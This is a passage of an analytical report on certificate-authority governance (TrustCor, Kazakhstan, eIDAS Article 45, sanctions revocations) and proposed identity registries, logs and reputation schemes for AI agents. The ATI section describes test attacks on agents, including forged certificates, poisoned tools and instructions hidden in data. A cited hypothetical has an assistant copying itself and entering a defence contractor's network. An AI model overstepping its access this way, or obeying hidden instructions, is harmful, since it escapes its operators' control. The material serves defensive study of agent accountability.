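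Mozilla (2022) concluded that the risk of keeping TrustCor outweighed the benefit to users, though it did not claim to have proved an offence. It found little benefit because TrustCor had justified its membership largely by the value of MsgSafe, and MsgSafe's own conduct had undermined that value. Google took a similar view. Its representative wrote that the findings might be described as coincidences, but that together they called the CA's honesty into question, and that it was up to TrustCor to answer them.

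This puts the burden of proof on the accused, which would be unacceptable in a criminal trial but is easier to defend for a CA, because membership of a root store is a privilege that lets a company sign certificates for any website. If TrustCor had misused that privilege against a few people, Firefox would not have noticed, since it did not yet check that certificates had been logged. A bank would probably dismiss a security guard on similar evidence, without waiting for a theft.

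The procedure was reasonable for a decision of this kind, but it had faults. TrustCor knew the allegations, had three weeks to answer, and received written reasons. However, no published rule specified which corporate connections would disqualify a CA, and Mozilla investigated the case, judged it and decided the penalty. The other root programs were no more accountable. Microsoft set its own cut-off at 1 November, before Mozilla had finished asking questions. Google announced Chrome's decision on 15 December and stated in a follow-up post that it includes or removes CAs "as it deems appropriate for user safety". It would be hard to stop a root program from using such a broad standard against a CA for worse reasons.

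### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

A government that wants to read its citizens' encrypted traffic can get around the root programs by making people install a root themselves. Kazakhstan first asked Mozilla, in 2015, to include a government root in Firefox, but Mozilla refused after learning that the government planned to use it for interception.

In July 2019, Kazakh internet providers began telling customers to install a "national security certificate", which was the government's root certificate. Once a customer had installed it, a provider could make its own certificate for Facebook and read the traffic. Anyone who hadn't installed it saw a warning and couldn't open the site. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Censored Planet project found interception of at least 37 domains, including some owned by Google, Facebook and Twitter.

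Certificate logs would not have exposed this. Browsers apply logging rules only to the roots they ship with, because companies and schools often install their own roots to inspect traffic on their networks. Browsers also exempt these added roots from key pinning, the check that had revealed the DigiNotar attack.

Kazakhstan's government stopped the interception in August 2019 and called it a test. Later that month, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the root, even for people who had installed it. The government tried again with a new root in December 2020, and the three companies and Microsoft blocked that too.

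This was the most appealing use of the power to exclude an authority. Four foreign companies protected people in Kazakhstan from their own government, which no citizen could have done alone. But they did so by overruling a choice recorded on users' devices, on the ground that the state had forced people to make it. They were right about that, but the same power would be troubling if they used it against a root that people had freely chosen, and only the browser makers' employees decide whether a choice was free.

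### Article 45 of the EU's identity law

Since 2014, a European Union law called eIDAS has defined qualified certificates for website authentication (QWACs), which state the legal identity of a site's owner. Government-approved companies issue them under the supervision of a member state. Browser makers had mostly ignored them. In June 2021, the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS to require browsers to recognise QWACs and display the owner's identity.

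The Commission argued that people should be able to see who is behind a website, and that four American organisations should not decide whether a certificate that meets European law is valid in Europe. The second point is hard to dismiss, because anyone outside those organisations has so little say.

Critics objected mainly that browsers might be unable to remove an unsafe issuer. Article 45 of the draft could be read to mean that a browser had to accept any issuer a member state approved and could not impose further requirements, such as logging. The weakest supervisor among the 27 member states would then determine how secure everyone was, much as the weakest CA does now. European supervision had not prevented DigiNotar's failure in 2011. A government could also, in theory, approve a company that issued false certificates for interception, and browsers could not remove it until that same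 government agreed. Mozilla campaigned against the article, and in November 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against it.

The law passed in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 and entered into force that May. It still obliges browsers to recognise QWACs and show the identity in a user-friendly way, and it bars them from imposing requirements beyond those in the law. But lawmakers had added two concessions. The first is a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) under which the duty does not affect browsers' freedom to secure encrypted connections with whatever technology they think best. The second, Article 45a, lets a browser maker take precautionary measures if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of specific certificates. The browser maker must notify the Commission, the national supervisor and the companies concerned.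 If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

The recital allows a compromise in which a site uses an ordinary certificate from a CA in the root store for encryption, and a separate QWAC, tied to the first certificate, only to identify its owner. The browser would check the QWAC against the EU's list and display the owner's name, while its root program would keep control of the keys that protect the traffic. European standards provide for this arrangement and the older one, in which the QWAC is used for both encryption and identification.

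Most of the danger disappears if browsers can limit QWACs to displaying a name. Otherwise, Article 45a becomes crucial, and its wording fits some past removals better than others. The removals of DigiNotar and eMudhra would easily qualify. Entrust's probably would not, because Entrust had broken promises and missed deadlines but nobody doubted whom its certificates belonged to. TrustCor's would be harder still to justify, since no one could identify a bad certificate. The article is binding law in 2026, but no court has yet heard the kind of dispute that would settle its meaning, in which a browser maker wants to drop an issuer whose government wants to keep it.

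### Sanctions and Russian websites

States can also act through the CAs in their territory, without involving root programs. On 13 June 2026, GlobalSign, a CD with Belgian origins and a Japanese owner, began revoking the certificates of Russian companies. Other CAs followed, including HARICA in Greece. CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026) gives the fullest count, from the Russian domain company Ru-Center and the Russian CA TCI. Since July, foreign CAs had revoked 10,974 certificates belonging to about 1,300 organisations, including 4,830 revoked by GlobalSign, 3,456 by HARICA and 930 by the Italian CA Actalis.

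The count starts in July, so it leaves out the first wave. The people who compiled it also sell Russian certificates and gain from alarm about foreign ones. Still, their total is small compared with the early predictions, and CAs revoked only 108 certificates in October. CNews' *Рунету объявили войну. Начались массовые отзывы цифровых сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 domains were on the list and thought the number of certificates could reach hundreds of thousands or even millions.

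Some companies that lost their GlobalSign certificates went to HARICA, which then revoked the new ones too quickly for owners to react, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026). Mobile apps that accept only one certificate would lose contact with their servers until the owner released an update. Moving to a foreign domain name didn't help much either, since about 14% of the revocations were outside Russia's national domains. CNews' *У «дочек» российских компаний в СНГ массово отзывают SSL-сертификаты* (2026) reports a separate count of 220 certificates revoked from Russian companies' offices in neighbouring countries.

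Ru-Center also says that a company can lose its certificate without being on a sanctions list. Anyone can send a CA a complaint, and the CA's checks sometimes go wrong. In later waves, Ru-Center persuaded CAs to spare some certificates. Like TrustCor, the certificate owners had no formal appeal, but they did have an intermediary with an interest in arguing for them.

### Did the Forum order the revocations?

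The head of GlobalSign's Russian subsidiary told partners in a letter that the revocations were due to a change in the Forum's rules. The letter, quoted in РИА Новости's *GlobalSign начал отзыв цифровых SSL-сертификатов у российских компаний* (2026), called the Forum a global regulator and said its new requirements implied enforcing international sanctions. Russian newspapers added that the change took effect on 4 May 2026 and required checks against American and European sanctions lists. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) and IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) repeated the explanation in English.

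The CA/Browser Forum's own documents mostly contradict that claim. Its *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* do contain a compulsory check: a CA may not issue an extended validation certificate to an applicant on any government list that bars business with it "under the laws of the country of the CA's jurisdiction(s) of operation". For CAs with operations in the United States, the guidelines name the American lists. But the clause covers only extended validation certificates, and it defers to national law, so a CA with no presence in a country that has sanctioned Russia would have no list to apply.

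The clause also predates the version of the guidelines that took effect on 4 May 2026. That version came from the same routine ballot that Apple and Mozilla had voted for in February. The summary by Aleksieieva (2026), in *Discussion Period Begins*, lists corrected links, clearer definitions and similar repairs, and does not mention sanctions. *Denied Lists and Other Legal Block Lists*, a copy of the rules for extended validation certificates that sign software, contains an almost identical clause and dates from no later than July 2025. In Russia, the website OpenNet noticed the mistake within a day. ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026) relays OpenNet's finding that the requirement was already in a version from 2022.

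GlobalSign's letter was partly right. The Forum's rules prohibit a CA from issuing an extended validation certificate to a company already under sanctions, and require the CA to revoke any it has issued. But this can't explain all the revocations. Of the 108 certificates revoked in October, 24 were wildcards, which cover every name one level below a domain, and the Forum does not allow extended validation wildcards for ordinary domains.

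National and EU law is the more likely cause. GlobalSign, HARICA and Actalis all operate in the EU. OpenNet suggested that GlobalSign had relied on an exception for services that keep the internet secure, until its lawyers or a regulator decided that issuing certificates was an ordinary commercial IT service. GlobalSign has not confirmed this. Let's Encrypt, an American organisation, had also stopped serving sanctioned parties shortly before.

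The mistaken explanation was convenient for the Russian subsidiary, which could tell angry customers that the decision was up to a distant regulator. It also shows how easily people mistake who holds power in this system. The Forum can't revoke a certificate, and it can't make a CA revoke one unless root programs enforce its rules. In this case the decisive pressure probably came from governments.

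### Russia's own CA

Russia has had a national CA under its digital ministry since 2021, and has offered free certificates through the state services portal since an earlier wave of foreign revocations in March 2022. Russian browsers and operating systems also accept certificates from TCI. Chrome, Safari and Firefox don't include the Russian roots, so sites that switched to Russian certificates no longer open normally in those browsers. TechRadar mentions the Federal Tax Service among the state services affected.

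Russian users can install the national root by hand or use a Russian browser. Either choice gives the state's CA the technical ability to sign certificates for other websites, unless the software restricts which domain names it may cover. Kazakhstan wanted the same ability in 2019. The motive differs, because Russian site owners need certificates that foreign CAs can't withdraw, and an honest national CA would meet that need. But users can't tell from the root how it will be used.

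Separate trust systems would also weaken the sanction that root programs depend on. A CA that sells only to Russian sites whose visitors use Russian browsers loses nothing if Google rejects it. Outsiders would have less influence over how carefully such a CA checks applicants, and fewer chances to see its mistakes unless it logged its certificates publicly.

TCI's director told CNews that Russia needs certificates that the whole world recognises. For websites, that still means persuading the same four root programs. They could admit a Russian CA only if they believed it would refuse its government's orders to issue false certificates, and it is hard to see what evidence would convince them. If they blocked the Russian roots, as they blocked Kazakhstan's, people who had installed those roots to reach their tax office would lose access to it in Chrome, Safari and Firefox.

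## 2024 to 2026: registries and logs proposed for AI agents

An ordinary certificate can identify the domain behind an AI agent that runs at a web address, but it can't show what model or instructions the agent is running, who is legally responsible for it, or how it has behaved in the past. An agent that only sends requests to other people's websites doesn't need a certificate.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues made an early argument for giving AI systems identifiers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib write in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that this and similar approaches could solve the "thin" identity problem of tying each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. They think the "thick" problem of telling one AI agent from another would remain. In their invented example, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and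 consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one chose the route or how many were involved.

Most of the technical proposals deal with the narrower problem of identifying who runs an agent. One of the simplest is Web Bot Auth, under which the company running an agent signs the agent's web requests. Cloudflare and other network operators, which handle traffic for many websites, can then check the signature to tell a known company's agent from a program that falsely uses its name. But the signature is not evidence of the agent's past behavior. *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for logging agents' histories, lists Web Bot Auth among the systems that can't prove an agent's track record is genuine.

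### One registration in the Agent Name Service

GoDaddy, a CA, developed the Agent Name Service (ANS), which is one of the closest copies of the website system. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Suppose a company has an agent that works out whether customer reviews are favourable, and wants to register version 1.0.0 of it at sentiment-analyzer.example.com.

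The company creates the agent's keys, keeps the private keys to itself and applies to a registration authority. The application contains the domain name, the version number and at least one address where other agents can reach the agent. The company can also add a description of what the agent does and a code that identifies the company as a legal entity.

The registration authority checks that the company controls the domain, as a CA would, and then obtains two certificates. A public CA issues the server certificate, which covers the domain name and lets ordinary software connect securely. A private CA issues the identity certificate, which covers the versioned name ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com. Public CAs can't issue certificates for names of this kind.

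Next, the registration authority hashes the description, includes the hash in a signed record of the registration, and adds the record to a public append-only log. Nobody can undo the registration after this step, but the owner can revoke it. The company receives its certificates and publishes DNS records that point to the agent and its log entry.

When a registered agent contacts another, it presents its identity certificate, which shows its domain and version. The contacted agent replies with only a server certificate, so the caller has to look up that agent's version in DNS or the log.

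### What the version number proves

The company is supposed to register a new version whenever it changes the agent's code or configuration. Each new version gets a new identity certificate and a new log entry. Courtney writes in *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*, an article on GoDaddy's website, that the system revokes the old version after a grace period of 24 to 72 hours. The owner can revoke a compromised version immediately.

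Courtney and colleagues claim that ANS proves which version of an agent somebody declared, and when. Courtney goes further in writing that auditors could use the log to prove which version of the code handled a transaction, which seems too strong. The application contains neither the agent's code nor a hash of it, so a company could replace the model, rewrite its instructions and keep using the certificate for version 1.0.0. ANS has a monitoring service that compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but it doesn't check the code and can't revoke anything.

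Clients don't have to use the log. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking. A Bronze client checks only the certificate, a Silver client also checks the certificate's fingerprint in DNS, and a Gold client checks the log as well. An agent missing from the log could therefore still satisfy Bronze and Silver clients, whereas browsers reject unlogged certificates. The log's signing key is part of the registration authority's system, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if somebody stole it, every record in the log would become untrustworthy.

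ANS leaves judgements about conduct to others. Outside auditors can vouch for a company's security practices, and independent services can score agents from the log and from records of transactions and disputes. Courtney expects a misbehaving agent's score to drop before its certificate is revoked. If an attack made an agent start failing, other agents could see the lower score and refuse to deal with it while its certificate was still valid. The registration authority therefore doesn't have to judge its own customers, but the design leaves open who would run the scoring services and how anyone would check them.

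GoDaddy launched the registry as a "production alpha", an early version on live systems, on 31 October 2025.

### An individual draft is not a standard

Courtney and colleagues published their design as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. An individual draft is not a standard, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by posting it on its website. Certificate Transparency itself has only "Experimental" status at the IETF.

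Three other drafts from 2026 show how differently people can apply the idea of a certificate log to agents.

### A log of the agent's official status

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log for AI agents that use AGTP, a protocol designed for agents. An organisation called a governance platform issues a permanent founding document for each agent and uses a hash of the document as the agent's identifier. The log must accept five kinds of entry, which record that the platform has created, suspended, reinstated, deprecated or revoked an agent.

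None of these entries describes what the agent did. If an agent defrauded a hundred customers, the required entries would show no sign of it unless the platform suspended or revoked the agent, and even then they would not have to give the reason.

Hood emphasises that agents cannot forge their own records, because the platform signs every entry. But the platform also creates the agents and runs the log, so outsiders need protection from the platform too. It could leave out an embarrassing event or show different readers different logs. Monitors and witnesses would guard against such a split view, but Hood leaves the detailed rules for both to a later version. For now, a platform can choose whether to invite a witness to countersign its log.

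### A trust score inside the certificate

The draft *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) puts a trust score from 0 to 100 in each agent's certificate. The certificate also lists the tools the agent may use, its spending limits and the model it runs on. Anyone dealing with agents sets a minimum score and rejects those below it. A score of at least 80 gives the fullest access, including to financial operations.

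The score falls over time unless the agent keeps earning good reports:

current score = max(0, last score − decay rate × hours elapsed)

At a decay rate of 2 points an hour, which Sharif calls typical, an idle agent with 80 points falls to 60 after 10 hours and to zero after 40. Sharif regards this as a gentle form of revocation for agents that stop operating. But being idle isn't misconduct, and an agent that only prepares accounts at the end of each month would lose its points between jobs.

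Companies that deal with the agent report on its conduct. A successful operation adds 0.5 to 2 points to the agent's score, a policy violation subtracts 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero. Sharif leaves the method of reporting to a separate document, although the score depends on it.

Sharif expects people to try to inflate scores, and recommends that no single company be allowed to move an agent's score by more than 15 points. If an agent's score had decayed from 85 to 40, three colluding companies could still add 45 points within an hour and return it to the top tier. Sharif also recommends flagging any rise of more than 20 points in a day, which would probably catch this, but colluders could proceed more slowly or recruit more companies.

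A new agent can start with a high score. Sharif allows up to 30 points for evidence about the agent's identity and setup, 20 for the organisation's reputation, 15 for the origin of the model, 15 for evidence about the code and 20 for past conduct. An agent with no past can therefore reach

30 + 20 + 15 + 15 = 80,

which is just enough for the top tier on its first day.

The larger weakness is that each organisation runs the CA that scores its own agents. A company that wants its agents to access other companies' systems has a reason to score them generously. Sharif proposes separating the staff who calculate scores from those who run the CA, and letting other organisations subtract points from scores they consider inflated. But if each organisation has to work out how much to subtract, the score in the certificate saves it little effort.

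The logging rules are stricter than those of ANS. A CA must submit every certificate to at least one log, the log's operator must be independent of the CAs, and anyone dealing with the agent must reject an unlogged certificate. Certificates last an hour by default, and the CA should renew them halfway through. An agent that runs continuously would therefore need 48 a day, and about 210,000 such agents would need ten million, a daily total that Let's Encrypt first exceeded in September 2025. But expiry would limit the use of a stolen key to an hour. To stop an agent sooner, the CA can revoke it, and it publishes a new revocation list at least every minute. Revoking one agent also revokes any agents to which it has delegated work.

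### A witnessed history without a score

*The Agent Record* gives each agent its own log. The agent registers a public key, and the log records changes of key, statements by other agents about its conduct, and hashes of its stored memory. At the start of a session, the agent can hash its memory again and compare the result with the hash in the log. If the two differ, the memory has changed since the agent recorded the hash. A match doesn't mean that the memory is accurate.

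In the existing deployment, the registry signs a new tree head for the log every five minutes. Independent witnesses countersign it and publish their signatures somewhere the registry can't alter. An agent can export its history for others to check offline. If all the proofs succeed but no witness has signed, the checker must report the history as "consistent-unwitnessed", not fully verified. These checks make it hard to invent a good reputation overnight, because a false history's events would all have registration times later than the period they describe.

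The draft forbids registries from reducing the statements about an agent to a single score. Other agents can dispute a statement, and the dispute appears alongside the original. Readers must decide whom to believe, which takes longer than checking a score, but they can see who praised the agent.

Witnesses can't tell whether a statement is true, or whether anyone, including the agent, has failed to report an important event. They also can't stop the company that runs an agent from directing it as the company pleases. The log makes it harder for the company to deny later that it altered the record. The draft has rules for revoking a key but no procedure for expelling an agent.

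A registry called 1f916.ai uses the system and claims to have more than 600 agents. The draft describes these agents as a self-governing community, and they debated several of the draft's rules in public.

### Testing an agent against forged certificates

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a certificate system for agents and measured how many attacks it stopped. Each organisation runs its own CA, and partners accept each other's CAs without a shared root. A CA can certify only its own organisation's agents, so an attacker who compromised it could impersonate only that organisation. With most CAs on the web, the attacker could impersonate other organisations too.

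Software outside the AI model checks each request. It first checks that the sender signed the request with its own key, then that an accepted CA issued the certificate for the right organisation and that the certificate has not expired or been revoked. Before an agent acts, the software compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions. It also applies rules to each database operation, such as letting a partner read records but not change them, and writes every permitted operation to a signed log.

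The test simulated the offices of educational organisations. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks, including requests from strangers, forged and expired certificates, replaced models, poisoned tools, repeated transactions, and instructions hidden in data. In one attack, an agent asked another organisation to mark a student as graduated. That organisation's agent changed the record when ATI was off, but the software blocked the change when it was on. For most attacks they ran 75 trials, testing each of five wordings three times on each of five AI models.

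Forged-certificate attempts failed in 42 of 75 trials (56%) when ATI checked only that the sender had a key, and in all 75 once it also checked who had issued the certificate. With no checks, 53% of attempts failed, so requiring a key made no clear difference. The attacker had a real key but a certificate from an authority outside the group, so until ATI checked the issuer, an attempt failed only if the model itself refused it.

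A program that rejects every unknown issuer should reject all 75 attempts, so the 100% result confirms only that the program works correctly. The 56% result shows that a model's caution is a poor substitute for that program. That figure is less certain, though, because some models returned empty replies in the earlier runs, and Nguyen and Husain may have scored those as genuine answers. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old by late 2026, so newer ones might refuse more or fewer of the requests.

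Nguyen and Husain call this attack a "stolen certificate", but a thief who had also copied the agent's private key would pass the check, as would an agent with a certificate from a careless but accepted CA. Testing against certificates from unknown issuers therefore can't show how the system would handle CA failures like those at DigiNotar and Symantec. The federation also ran as a single program, so the experiment did not measure how quickly real partners would learn of a revocation.

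Across all 14 attacks, ATI raised the proportion stopped from 43% to 84%. For the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain measured at every stage, the proportion rose from 40% to 80%. ATI made no difference to instructions hidden in data, which were stopped about half the time with or without its checks. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% compared with 91%), and the checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds per request.

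The check on models and instructions stopped every attempt to replace them. But the version that Nguyen and Husain released for real use relies on reports from the computer that runs the calling agent. It can catch an outsider who tampers with the agent if that computer still reports accurately, but it can't catch a company that lies to its partners about which model it uses.

Nguyen and Husain did not build public certificate logs for ATI, and its log of actions belongs to the organisation that allowed those actions. The organisation could delete the latest entries without anyone noticing, and anyone holding its signing key could rewrite the whole log. Nguyen and Husain suggest outside witnesses as a remedy.

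### An open registry with half a million agents

The largest experiment is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It defines one registry for identities, one for feedback about agents and one for checks on their work. Anyone can register an agent or write feedback without approval. The standard reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026.

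By 1 September 2026, it held 530,266 registrations, according to the updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025). BNB Chain had 324,450 of these (61%), Ethereum itself had only 50,657, and the rest were on 14 other blockchains.

These figures don't measure how many working agents exist. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered barely more than one agent each. Shen and colleagues think this pattern fits people who open many accounts hoping to receive free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would do nothing about the pattern on BNB Chain. Shen and colleagues add that a registration fee would have no effect on the pattern on Avalanche, but this is doubtful, because a fee for each agent costs the same whether the agents belong to one address or many.

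The feedback registry had received 505,567 entries from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 each. About one address had written feedback for every 15 that had registered an agent. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, or 274 each, and on Gnosis a single address wrote every entry. Hundreds of good reviews for an agent may therefore come from hundreds of satisfied customers or from one friendly reviewer, and counting the reviews doesn't distinguish between the two.

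Shen and colleagues conclude that a registry whose feedback is controlled by a few dozen addresses is no more useful than an empty one. That is a fair judgement of Gnosis and probably of BNB Chain. It is less clear for Base, because they do not break down its feedback writers in the same way. By their figures, Base received roughly nine-tenths of all the feedback. A prolific address could also belong to a marketplace that passes on reviews from real buyers, but the registry doesn't require proof that a reviewer was a customer.

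Payment data also give little sign of much business behind the reviews. Shen and colleagues examined one payment system for agents on Base and found 432,913 payments totaling only $130,171. Nearly 95% were for less than a cent. Other payments on Base bypassed this system, so the true total is higher.

A registered identity is also a token that its owner can transfer along with its feedback, so a fraudster could buy a good record instead of earning one. Shen and colleagues suggest remedies that include requiring a deposit to register an agent and proof that the reviewer is a real person. Deposits would make false identities expensive, but would also bring back some of the cost of entry that an open registry avoids.

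### A registered company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose using company law to identify AI agents. Their "A-corp" would be a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. Website certificates are at most a loose model for the A-corp, because its main parts come from corporations and from the access keys that businesses already use in their software.

The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The company would have a unique number and a private key, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could issue limited tokens to other AI systems and withdraw them at any time. In the example of the slow internet connection, one copy of the assistant might be allowed only to inspect the network's settings, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the token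 before acting on the request. Investigators could trace the action through the tokens to the company and its owners.

This would solve the thin problem, provided the law recognised only actions with a valid token and people used A-corps. Arbel and colleagues argue that it would also solve the thick problem, without anyone having to decide whether two copies of a model are the same agent. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goals. If it gives wide permissions to an AI with different goals, it may lose both, and the company will be liable for whatever that AI does. Managers would therefore share control only with AI systems they trusted, and badly run companies would go broke. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent with consistent goals, and the law could influence that agent by taking its property.

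The argument assumes that AI managers are competent enough to protect the company's assets and that the company has enough assets to lose. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally risk only what he had put into the company. Someone could put in very little, let the AI cause expensive harm and start again with a new company. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that registering and funding each new company costs money. Both answers depend on courts acting against people they can find, which is harder when the owner lives abroad.

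A-corps would not need reputation scores, because victims could sue. They would need new laws, though, and Arbel and colleagues think it may eventually be wise to make A-corps compulsory for anyone who deploys a capable agent.

### Who controls each system

In several of these designs, the organisation that vouches for an agent also runs the agent or the log.

| Design | What it records | Who admits an agent | Who can revoke | Is conduct scored? | Status |
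|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Registration, renewal and revocation of each version | A registration authority, after a domain check | The owner, through the registration authority | By outside services | Production alpha since October 2025 |
| AGTP-LOG | Changes in an agent's official status | A governance platform | The same platform | No | Individual draft |
| APKI | Every certificate | The organisation's own CA | That CA; a root CA can revoke the CA itself | Yes, from 0 to 100 | Individual draft |
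| Agent Record | Keys, statements about conduct, hashes of memory | A registry, once the agent proves it has a key | The holder of the key can revoke the key | Single-number scores are forbidden | Individual draft; one registry claims over 600 agents |
| ATI | Permitted database operations | Each organisation's own CA | Each organisation, through its own list | No, but one suspicious pattern raises a flag | Simulation and released software |
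| ERC-8004 | Identities, feedback and checks on work | Nobody | No central body | Anyone can write feedback | 530,266 registrations by September 2026 |
| A-corp | Owners and changes of ownership | A public registry | The AI manager withdraws tokens; courts can take assets | No | Legal proposal |

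## What the certificate case shows about a reputation system for AI agents

The registries and logs proposed for AI agents mostly record who an agent is or what others report about it. They rely on other people to read the record and turn away agents that misbehave. Biologists and economists have modeled conditions under which this can succeed, and the history of certificates helps show whether a real system can meet them. A conclusion about agents is an inference from those models and that history unless an author is named.

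### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because that person has helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled it in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* as a game between strangers. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and one of the two can help the other. If they help, the helper loses c and the recipient gains a larger amount, b. The same two players almost never meet again, so a player's only reason to help is that others may learn of it.

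In the simplest version, a player has a good reputation if he helped the last time he could and a bad one if he refused. Some players never help. The others, called discriminators, refuse only when they know that the partner's reputation is bad, and q is the probability that they know the partner's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund found that discriminators can hold out against players who never help only if

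q > c/b.

Suppose everyone else discriminates and one player saves c by refusing to help. His reputation stays bad until his next chance to help, and in a long game he will need help once, on average, before then. The partner he meets knows about the refusal with probability q, and if so withholds b. He therefore loses qb on average, so he does better to help only if qb is larger than c. With c = 1 and b = 5, q must be above 0.2. If q is 0.1, he saves 1 and loses 0.5 by refusing, so he does better to refuse, but if q is 0.5, he loses 2.5 and does better to help.

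The game also has to last long enough for a bad reputation to hurt. The average number of rounds must exceed

(bq + c) / (bq − c),

which is about 2.3 when q is 0.5 and 9 when q is 0.25. A record that few people consult can therefore discipline only those who expect to stay for a long time. There must also be enough discriminators to begin with, since a bad reputation costs nothing among people who don't check.

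In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100, where ten witnesses were a much smaller share. Public logs removed a similar limit for certificates, because anyone can look up what a CA issued to a stranger.

Nowak and Sigmund assume that whatever players know about each other is true. Their scoring also gives a bad mark to anyone who refuses to help, even if the player they refuse is a known cheat. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later studies found that such simple scoring can't keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help by mistake. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight rules of judgement that can. Rules of this kind also consider whom the player refused. An agent log would need to record similar context,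 or a company that turned away a fraudulent agent would look unhelpful. Browser makers faced a similar problem with Symantec, because if only one browser had rejected its certificates, that browser would have looked broken.

People may also disagree about who is good. Standard models assume that each player has a single public reputation, as if a central authority had set it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how private judgements diverge and how the disagreement spreads. If Ann helps Bob, and Carol thinks Bob is a cheat, Carol may start to distrust Ann. Noisy private judgements can even split a population into groups that barely cooperate, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. A shared log gives everyone the same facts, but they may still draw different conclusions. This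 counts somewhat against designs, such as *The Agent Record*, that forbid a common score and leave every reader to judge.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents built on language models. It proves that self-interested players never help if only the two players involved see what happened, or if everyone knows which round is the last. With a public history, or public reports from recipients, cooperation can last if players care enough about the future. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and each act of help takes c from the giver and gives b to the recipient. A giver must therefore value the next round's benefit at c/b of its face value or more, which is a fifth when c = 1 and b = 5. Universal refusal also remains a stable outcome, because a player gains nothing from a good reputation if nobody uses reputations to decide whom to help.

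They then tested eight language models. Without public reports, four ordinary chat models helped between 0% and 36% of the time. Adding reports increased cooperation, and the other agents gradually shut out those that kept refusing to help. Models trained to reason followed the incentives more closely than chat models, which sometimes helped when they gained nothing by it. The chat models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, which were old by late 2026, so the exact percentages mean little now. If the pattern holds for newer models, a badly designed reputation system will do more harm as agents get better at detecting when refusals go unpunished.

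The result about a known last round is a problem for agents, because a company may create an agent for a single task and delete it an hour later. The agent then has no future dealings to protect, and its conduct affects the company's future dealings only if others connect that conduct with the company's name.

### Agents that can change their names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when anyone can discard a bad name and return with a new one. In its game, two strangers gain 1 each if both behave well. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has changed names.

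Players can keep one another honest by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round, but if they can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by taking a new name. Cooperation then survives because newcomers have to "pay their dues" by tolerating occasional cheating from players with good records until they have records of their own. In Friedman and Resnick's examples from early online trading, an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and people who swapped playing cards by post expected a newcomer to send his card first.

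Dues discourage cheating, but they fall on honest newcomers too. If a fraction α of players leaves each round and new players replace them, the average gain per round drops from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

Players who stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) lose about 5% of the possible gain, and those who stay for four (α = 0.25) lose about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. The loss grows as identities become shorter-lived, which suggests it would be a serious problem for agents that last an hour.

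An entry fee could replace the dues, but they show that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest players, and a moderate fee may keep those players out without deterring the cheats. If cheats forfeit a deposit instead, a central authority has to decide who cheated. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person one name for each setting and never replaces it. The intermediary can use a cryptographic method called a blind signature to certify the name without seeing it, so the person stays anonymous but can't start again under a new name.

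A reputation system for AI agents needs some way to tell people apart. ERC-8004, the open registry, has none, and hundreds of thousands of addresses had each registered about one agent on it. An intermediary could probably issue one name to each registered company, but not to each agent, because nobody can say how many agents a set of copies counts as. Some people could still form a new company after every fraud, so the name would also need to be costly to obtain.

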